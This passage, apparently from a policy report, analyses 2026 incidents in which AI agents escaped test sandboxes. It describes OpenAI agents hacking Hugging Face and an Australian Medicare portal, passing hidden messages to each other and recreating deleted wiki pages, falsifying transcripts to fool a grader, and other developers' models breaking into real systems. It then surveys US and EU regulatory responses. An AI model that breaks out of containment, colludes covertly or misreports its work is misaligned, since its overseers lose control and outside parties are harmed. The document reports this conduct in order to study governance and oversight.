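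Transluce and its collaborators found two cruder episodes, in which agents tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website and one belonging to Canada's national library and archives. Other agents probed sites across the federal government, including those of the White House and the Department of Justice, sometimes in violation of the sites' rules. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found no case in which an agent had obtained non-public information, so "intrusions" would be too strong a word for these cases. Some of the activity could not be clearly traced to OpenAI.

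The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records and worked from the data of two public internet services. One was a Portuguese web archive that the agents had used to send requests to other sites. If the agents had chosen services that keep no public records, these attempts might still be unknown.

Volunteers and journalists found other activity in a similar way. According to SiliconANGLE, a moderator of the German wiki DSeWiki noticed in June that agents were leaving each other messages there, and when the moderator started deleting them, the agents created backup pages. On September 9, Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate. The reporters considered this closer to spam than hacking, but noted that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for months.

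| Case | Who noticed first | Who learned of it from whom, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' secret messages inside OpenAI, from May 12 | An OpenAI team, in late May | The public, from OpenAI's researchers, on August 5 |
| Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 13 | Hugging Face, from OpenAI, on July 20, nine days after the attack began |
| Medicare portal, June 18 | OpenAI, by August 12 | Services Australia, from OpenAI, on September 10, after 84 days |
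| SEC and Census Bureau websites | OpenAI, with some details from Transluce | The public, from OpenAI, on September 25 |
| US Department of Education website | Transluce | The public, from Transluce, on September 25 |

Other developers had similar failures. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told, falsely, that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide their actions.

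In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* notes that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a similar case.

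All these disclosures followed OpenAI's announcement of July 21, which may have prompted the other developers to search their own records or made it less embarrassing to publish what they already knew. Either way, one well-publicized incident brought out information about several others within two months, which is a point in favour of learning from incidents.

### Misaligned agents or a careless company

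The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts who report on the technology's risks and benefits, published its first thematic brief on September 21, about the Hugging Face attack. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said researchers had long expected people to lose control of AI if three conditions came together: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three were present that summer. The panel conceded in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they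 do.

Two weeks later, the researchers Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had presented corporate misconduct as a technical mystery. They argued that the system had done what its makers built it to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They wanted the law to hold the company liable, and thought talk of losing control drew attention away from the people who had made the decisions.

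Others had already made parts of this case. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called the story of rogue machines a distraction from the real problem, according to Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). The security company Recorded Future published *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

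The critics have strong evidence. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, the traits that made the attack possible. It gave the agents tasks they could not solve, let a test continue after the June 27 alarm, and restarted its tests two days after discovering that somebody had taken over the software store. If The New York Times's sources are right, executives also put a release date ahead of a request for better monitoring. Engineers at Uber had switched off their test car's emergency brake under similar pressure.

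But it goes too far to say that the system did what OpenAI built it to do. The company wanted to measure its models' abilities, and the attack on Hugging Face ruined the measurement without improving any agent's score. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorized and continued anyway. OpenAI also found that forbidden messages between agents had become more common during one training run. A better sandbox would have limited the damage but not removed the agents' tendency to break rules.

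Tucker and colleagues reply that an agent's written reasoning is only text plausible given its training, and that nobody should read intentions into it. This is a fair warning against phrases such as "willingly took the risk", which they quote from the panel's brief, but it does not affect the main finding that about 700 agents took part in an attack nobody had ordered. Whether or not the agents intend anything, an engineer who wants to prevent the next attack needs to know what makes such behaviour more likely.

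The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google could mean that current training methods produce reckless agents at any company, or that competing companies all take similar shortcuts with their tests. Anthropic's incidents involved both problems, since a person made the configuration error and the models then continued despite signs that the targets were real.

The two sides disagree most about what to do. Changing the environment would have been the easiest remedy for the July attack. OpenAI cut the sandboxes off within about a day of the alarm, and no method for removing misaligned goals is as quick. The critics are therefore right that ordinary care would probably have prevented this attack. The panel worries that ordinary care may not be enough once agents understand the safeguards and plan around them. The falsified transcripts are early evidence of this, although the agents were trying to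 fool a grader that did not exist.

Liability would also work less well than the critics suggest unless companies had to report incidents. A victim can sue only if it knows about the harm and who caused it. Services Australia did not know that an agent had been in its system until OpenAI's email, and Hugging Face went to the police without a suspect. Tucker and colleagues quote the panel's doubts about liability, including that losses could be too large for one company to pay. Those doubts are reasonable for a catastrophe, but they don't apply to a break-in of this size because OpenAI could easily pay for the damage.

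The panel has also drawn criticism for its reported close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). Most of the facts in the brief come from the two companies involved and from METR's investigators, so readers can check them without relying on the panel.

### What only an incident could teach

Some of the lessons were so new that no regulator would have thought to write a rule about them. OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes to keep them isolated from one another. It learned that agents with different tasks could find each other, divide up the work and take on each other's goals, and that a few broken test questions could push them towards attacking outsiders. Aaron Wildavsky had this kind of discovery in mind when he argued that people become safer through trial and error. The damage was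 also small enough for people to learn from it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, described the attack as a major warning shot that might be the last.

However, OpenAI could have learned several of these lessons from late May, without waiting for an attack. The first notes between agents were near misses. Under a system like the Accident Sequence Precursor programme for nuclear plants, OpenAI would have had to report them, and analysts could have asked which safeguards remained between the agents and the internet. Other developers would then have had a reason to look for the same behaviour in their own tests before July.

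Soon after OpenAI's announcement, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such episodes and let outsiders investigate the causes of the worst ones. METR had already documented dozens of less serious cases across all the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The proposed investigations would still need the companies' consent.

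### What outsiders could not see

OpenAI's July 21 announcement gave the impression that its agents had attacked one company over a few days. In late July, OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed passwords to enter accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). On August 5, its researchers told a security conference that the agents' secret cooperation went back to May, the newsletter AISN reported. The other websites, the Medicare portal and the employees' warnings became public in September.

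Part of this delay was unavoidable, because OpenAI had to search the records of billions of runs and did not know in July what it would find. It had less excuse for its silence about the message board, which its staff had seen before the attack. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on July 23, and the company promised a technical report without giving a date. Even the technical report identifies one of the affected companies only as "Organization 1".

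Outsiders learned the rest through leaked emails, web archives and an alert wiki moderator. In the Australian case, a senator could ask for documents, but the minister released only the government's papers. OpenAI's internal records from the 29 days before it sent the email remain private.

A right to inspect those records would not have revealed everything. OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare break-in, and an inspector would have had no better way to search. The right would have been most useful on June 27 and July 5, when staff already had evidence that agents were getting around their restrictions and had to decide whether to continue testing. An inspector with the power to halt the tests could have demanded to know what the agents had been doing before allowing testing to resume. OpenAI made both decisions alone, and the people at Hugging Face who bore the risk did not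 know about them.

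## What governments did after the 2026 break-ins

By early December 2026, nearly five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Congress had passed no safety law for frontier AI, and governments had agreed on no binding international rules in response. AI companies had made new promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating two of the companies, and both had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them. These months are a first test of a March 2026 prediction about what it would take for governments to act.

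### The prediction

Chatham House, a research institute in London, argued that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. It said several parties could block an agreement. Private companies control the most capable models and much of the computing power. The United States and China both want to lead in AI, and neither trusts the other to limit military uses. Many smaller powers are counting on AI for economic growth and do not want to slow it down. Governments have therefore mostly settled for transparency rules, risk categories and voluntary restraint.

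A crisis could change this because leaders would have less time to decide, opponents would find it harder to block a decision, and coordination would start to look like a solution. Chatham House's examples are Chernobyl, which led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stronger capital requirements for banks. Experts had long understood the risks in both cases. An AI crisis might take the form of frozen financial markets, autonomous weapons that cross a red line, or model failures that show people clearly had less control than they thought.

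Chatham House did not recommend waiting for such an event, warning that "crises have not reliably produced good governance" and that unprepared governments may end up with a badly designed system that soon fails. The quality of the rules depends on the institutional and technical work done before a crisis.

### From mandatory testing to a voluntary accord

Before the break-ins, the Trump administration considered an early draft of an executive order that proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House scrapped it in May. The order Trump signed in June only asks companies to submit models voluntarily for government review 30 days before release, according to The Next Web. If the break-ins had overcome resistance to binding rules, the administration could have revived the earlier draft.

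On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, US officials met the largest AI companies at the White House and produced another voluntary framework for frontier models. The officials kept its contents private, which annoyed smaller developers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

On September 29 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a short accord on AI safety. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Both describe the same signing and signatories, so the two names evidently refer to one document.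 "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.

Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
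2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

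The accord has no penalties and no public enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies understood "they have to self-police", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The article adds that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them before. A company's own staff, its board or an auditor it chooses carries out every check, and none of the four layers requires the company to tell the government, the public or the victim about a break-in.

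The second layer addresses a weakness at OpenAI, where employees' findings about the agents' message board had not reached the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. A team responsible for following up every such finding might have connected them to the incident. To prevent the attack, the team would also have needed the authority to stop a test that executives wanted to finish, and the accord lets each company decide whether to grant that authority.

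People who signed the accord or advised on it disagreed about how much it had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the work as finished. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, like Amodei, called it a start.

A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, met the companies on December 3 and agreed the first deadlines with them. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will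 aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, because journalists can ask in January which companies have named an auditor. But the commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

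### Bills in Congress

In April 2026, before the break-ins, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bipartisan bill to require safety testing of AI models. Five months later it had stalled, along with dozens of other proposals. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a way to shut AI systems down, known as a kill switch, but couldn't interest enough colleagues. The chairman of the responsible House committee expects no vote on AI legislation before 2027. These details come from a New York Times investigation that Parekh (2026) summarized in the newsletter post *AI*.

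Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models 45 days before release and report incidents within 72 hours or 30 days, depending on the case. A single objection stopped the bill, because the Senate can skip its usual procedure only if no senator objects. Chatham House expects a crisis to weaken vetoes of this kind, but this one succeeded despite the break-ins.

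The bill might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents mainly responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI was still testing internally, so a right of access that begins 45 days before release could have come too late. The choice of reporting deadline also matters, because OpenAI's 29-day wait before reporting the Medicare break-in would have met a 30-day deadline but not a 72-hour one.

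### Laws that already apply

The companies faced legal risk even without a new law. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

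The FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which could make the White House accord stronger than it looks. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models and this is false, the FTC could treat the statement as deception, even though the promise was voluntary. It could not easily do the same to a company that made no promise. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies he expected to deal with misuse of AI.

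OpenAI also faces a private class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, under a California law against computer fraud. Hacking laws mainly cover people who knowingly break into a system, and nobody ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. If the court agrees, developers will have a stronger reason to contain their tests. Even an undecided case has some effect. Duball writes that Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

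Two states have laws written for frontier developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It is due to take effect at the start of 2027.

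SB 53 would probably have revealed little about the summer's break-ins because it defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attacks on Hugging Face and Medicare caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but not if it happens during a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the falsified transcripts at OpenAI met this standard. The law requires reports of the worst accidents but leaves out many near misses, the kind of event that gave nuclear regulators most of their evidence.

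### Evaluators inside the companies

The most unusual change since July came from the companies. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, access similar to its own employees'. The company can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

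These arrangements reduce a problem that the investigators faced in August, when OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. An evaluator who is already on site when an alarm goes off can ask about the agents' activity before the evidence is weeks old.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The evaluators have similar access but lack the examiners' authority. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. If they discovered a dangerous training run, they could warn the company and perhaps the public, but they could not stop it. American nuclear plants also accept visits from inspectors employed by the industry's own institute, but the federal regulator can close a plant that ignores those inspectors.

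### Proposals for binding rules

Amodei went further than the accord in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and have evaluators inside their companies. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people could study it first. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development. In December his plan was still an outline for a law.

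International efforts have produced less. On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, which matters more than the soft wording because an alert system works only for the developers that belong to it.

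Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, or by November 2027 (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Trump had already told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control the technology.

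The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Chatham House had considered such limited coordination possible in narrow areas. Such a channel can help two governments avoid misreading an incident without requiring either to accept limits on what its companies build.

### Is "vacuum" the right word?

Parekh says the New York Times investigation describes AI companies as largely left to police themselves, which he calls a "policy vacuum". However, a federal agency is collecting evidence, a court is hearing a case about the main incident, and California has a dedicated statute. The table shows how the powers to obtain information and act differ among the three.

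| Body in the United States | What it can learn | What it can do after a harm | Can it stop a training run in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House task force | What the companies report under the accord | Nothing under the accord | No |
| FTC | Documents and testimony that it demands | Act against unfair or deceptive practices | It has no general power to approve or refuse training |
| Courts | Evidence from the parties to a lawsuit | Award damages or issue orders | Only if somebody sues in time and shows a legal ground |
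| California, under SB 53 | Safety frameworks, risk summaries and some incident reports | Seek fines | No |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | A great deal, within agreed limits | Publish their findings | No |

Nearly all the legal powers in the table apply after something has gone wrong. Most law works this way, and it is often enough, because a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful even if nobody has to approve its plans. It is not enough when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, or when nobody can trace the harm to its source.

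This approach may not stop a dangerous training run. If a developer's staff believe that the next model may be able to break out of its sandbox, and executives decide to train it anyway, no US agency has the job of reviewing that decision. A court could in principle order the company to stop, but somebody outside would first have to learn of the plan, bring a case and show that training the model was likely to break a law or cause an unlawful injury. Outside evaluators might learn of the plan but would have no right to halt it.

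The United States has a partial governance vacuum, and oversight is weakest before a harm occurs. The phrase "policy vacuum" is too strong for hacking, fraud or false advertising, where agencies and courts have both a mandate and power, but it is accurate for the decision to start or continue training a frontier model. A legislature would therefore add little by passing another law against hacking, while a body that could inspect and suspend a training run would have a power that nobody has now.

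### The case against new rules

Trump's main argument for leaving AI companies alone is competition with China. He describes AI as a race with no "second place". This argument is strongest against rules that delay training. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are six months ahead and Chinese developers never wait. One 90-day delay under Amodei's plan would use up about half the lead, and a second would nearly eliminate it. Anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than a somewhat less careful American one has a serious reason to oppose such delays, at least until China accepts them too.

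The competition argument is much weaker against reporting rules, because telling an agency about a break-in within three days does not slow down training. Pausing the ExploitGym tests after the June 27 alarm would not have reduced OpenAI's lead much either, and the company lost more time dealing with the attack. Competition is therefore a poor reason to have no rules, though it is a reason to choose them carefully and to seek agreement with China on the ones that would delay companies.

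Sacks made a different objection in December, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Capture occurs when an industry or its largest companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Safety rules can give large companies an advantage even when nobody acts in bad faith, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If audits and assessments cost $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of it, and a start-up with $40 million pays 25%. Suspicion is reasonable when market leaders ask for rules that smaller rivals would find harder to meet.

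Lawmakers can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by limiting the rules to the largest developers, as California did with the strictest parts of SB 53. Amodei's proposal would also let the government block his own company's training runs, which suggests that the aim is not only to protect profits. The stronger reply is that voluntary arrangements are open to capture too. The companies that signed the White House accord will write the standards their auditors use to judge them. The August framework was a private arrangement between officials and the largest developers, and smaller developers complained about that. A public law at least goes through hearings where competitors can object.

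Capture can also happen after a good law has passed. A new AI agency that hired most of its staff from three developers, and expected them to return, could become as weak a supervisor as the Office of Thrift Supervision was before 2008. Supporters of new rules have said too little about how to fund and staff an agency to prevent this.

Chatham House accepts the remaining objection, that rules written in haste are often bad. Detailed requirements may also go out of date before they take effect. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete.

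Rushed lawmaking is mainly a danger for governments that have no legislation drafted. Trahan and Obernolte wrote their bill before the break-ins, and Congress could have spent the summer improving it. If a much worse incident forces Congress to act within weeks, it will use whatever drafts exist. Opponents who fear bad emergency laws therefore have a reason to help write better drafts now, even if they would rather never pass them.

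### Why the break-ins are a weak test

In the months since July, an alarming series of incidents took place and no binding rules followed. This is consistent with Chatham House's prediction that binding global rules may be possible only after a crisis, because the prediction does not imply that every crisis will lead to rules. A binding agreement among the major powers in a calm year would be evidence against it. The nearest thing to a counterexample came before the break-ins, when the European Union and California both passed binding AI laws without waiting for a disaster. Those laws show that crises are not necessary everywhere, though neither binds the United States and China to each other.

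A stronger claim, that a crisis makes binding rules likely, is easier to test. The break-ins are still poor evidence about it, because they probably weren't a crisis in the relevant sense. They did little lasting damage, and voters did not lose savings or relatives as they did when Lehman Brothers failed and two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. However, Chatham House's own list of possible crises includes model failures that expose a gap between assumed and actual human control. That fairly describes what happened at OpenAI, so supporters of the claim can't entirely dismiss the break-ins as evidence.

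Some invented numbers show how little the evidence should change anyone's mind. Suppose that if the stronger claim is true, a crisis has a 60% chance of producing binding rules within five months, and any other five-month period has a 2% chance. If the claim is false, the chance is 2% either way. Someone who starts out undecided, at 50%, and then sees no rules should revise the probability of the claim to

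P(no rules if true) / [P(no rules if true) + P(no rules if false)]

If the break-ins were certainly a crisis, the absence of rules lowers the probability of the claim from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.98), or 29%. If there is only a one in ten chance that they were a crisis, the probability of no rules under the claim rises to 0.92, and the probability of the claim falls only to 48%, so the observer learns almost nothing.

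Five months is also a short time. Congress passed its main financial reform 22 months after Lehman's bankruptcy and its aviation reform 21 months after the second MAX crash. If a real crisis had only a 10% chance of producing a law within five months, the result would again be 48%, even for an observer who was sure the break-ins were a crisis. Governments can move faster on narrow measures. Five months after Chernobyl, they adopted a treaty requiring countries to notify each other quickly of nuclear accidents that could affect them. Nothing comparable exists for AI yet, although the channel between the United States and China might develop into something similar.

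The same flexibility makes the prediction hard to disprove. Whenever an incident does not lead to rules, a supporter can reply that it was not bad enough. To avoid this, supporters of the crisis theory would have to state in advance how much damage they think would lead to rules and how much time governments would need to respond.

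## The European Union's law on systemic risk from AI

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is the main attempt so far to regulate systemic risk from AI before a disaster, so it is evidence on whether governments can close the oversight gap. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Those rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

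### What the Act covers

The Act uses the term "systemic risk" more narrowly than economists do. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, break the Act's definition into three conditions. The risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the model.

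The Act presumes that a model has these advanced abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. A common rule of thumb for estimating the number is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. An invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and fall under the stricter rules.

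A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which makes the threshold easy to apply. But it measures the effort that went into a model rather than the model's danger. As Hacker and colleagues point out, it can miss a small model embedded in critical infrastructure and catch a large one that hardly anybody uses. The Commission can partly correct this by designating a smaller model as a systemic risk, and a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) can argue that its large model poses no such risk.

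Providers of all general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also:

- test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and tampering.

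### How a provider accepts or rejects a risk

The Act leaves the details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in some other way. Hacker and colleagues write that companies following the Code are presumed to meet the law. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, write that a provider may cite the Code as evidence of compliance but that only official European standards create such a presumption, and the wording of the Act supports them. No such standards exist yet for general-purpose models.

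The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

1. **Identify.** The provider describes how people could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model. In one scenario, agents might escape from a test environment and keep working after staff try to stop them.
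2. **Analyse.** It tests the model for the relevant abilities and tendencies, such as evading monitoring, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. **Accept or reject.** It compares the results with limits it has set and justified beforehand, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.
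4. **Respond.** If the risk is too high, the provider adds safeguards or restricts or withdraws the model, and then repeats the assessment.

Suppose a provider decides that agents may escape in no more than one test run in 1,000, and it sees no escapes in 2,000 runs. When an event has not occurred in n independent runs, the highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. Here that is about one in 667, which is above the limit, so a provider that wants 95% confidence should reject the risk for now. It would need about 3,000 runs without an escape to accept it.

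Even that might not be enough. At one escape per 1,000 runs, a company running 20,000 agents should expect about 20 to escape. The calculation also treats each run as independent, but OpenAI's agents left notes that helped others escape. The Code tells providers to consider whether a model might collude with other AI systems, but a provider that tests agents one at a time will not find out whether it does.

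The provider also chooses its own limits. It must justify them to the AI Office and generally let outside evaluators test the model, but the Office still depends heavily on what the company reports, much as the FAA depended on Boeing when it approved the 737 MAX. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that several nonprofits, members of the European Parliament and researchers called in an open letter for the EU to build the capacity to check providers' statements, for example about how much computation they used.

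The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents are stricter. A signatory must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. If the Medicare break-in had counted as such a breach in the EU, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 17 at the latest, more than three weeks before it emailed the Australian agency. But the report would have gone to the regulator, which would still have had to warn the victim.

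Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. But according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI notified the EU after announcing the attack publicly.

### Enforcement since August 2026

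The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order its provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If skipping some safety work saved that company €100 million, the threat of a fine alone would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying the maximum was more than one in six. The prospect of losing European customers could matter more. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

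A company's chance of being caught breaking the law depends partly on how many people enforce it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in the year, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The Office can also consult a panel of 60 independent scientists, whom the Commission appointed in June (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*). A team of this size can investigate a few serious cases a year, but it cannot monitor every large test at every developer.

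According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained its powers. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. On October 9 the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In its requests to leading developers, the Commission asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In November it also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, whether those incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

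Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By December 6, the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall over the break-ins.

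An exemption in the Act could stop the cases. It covers research, and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore covers the break-ins. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources disagree and think the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased research model better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company was already selling.

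If the lawyers are right, the EU has almost the same gap as the United States during development, the most dangerous stage. The Code covers development as well as sale, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law behind it. The Commission could then keep a dangerous model off the European market but not stop the test in which that model first attacks somebody.

The Act therefore answers only half of the objection that oversight is too hard to achieve. It shows that a large group of democracies can pass binding rules without a catastrophe to force them, but not yet that the rules prevent harm. Providers already had legal duties during the break-ins of June and July 2026, although the Commission could not yet punish anyone for ignoring them. Schwab and colleagues describe the policy writer Anton Leicht's view that implementation has repeatedly been delayed and that enforcement against frontier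 developers is politically fragile. A completed case against an American company would be good evidence against his claim about enforcement.

### What the digital omnibus delayed

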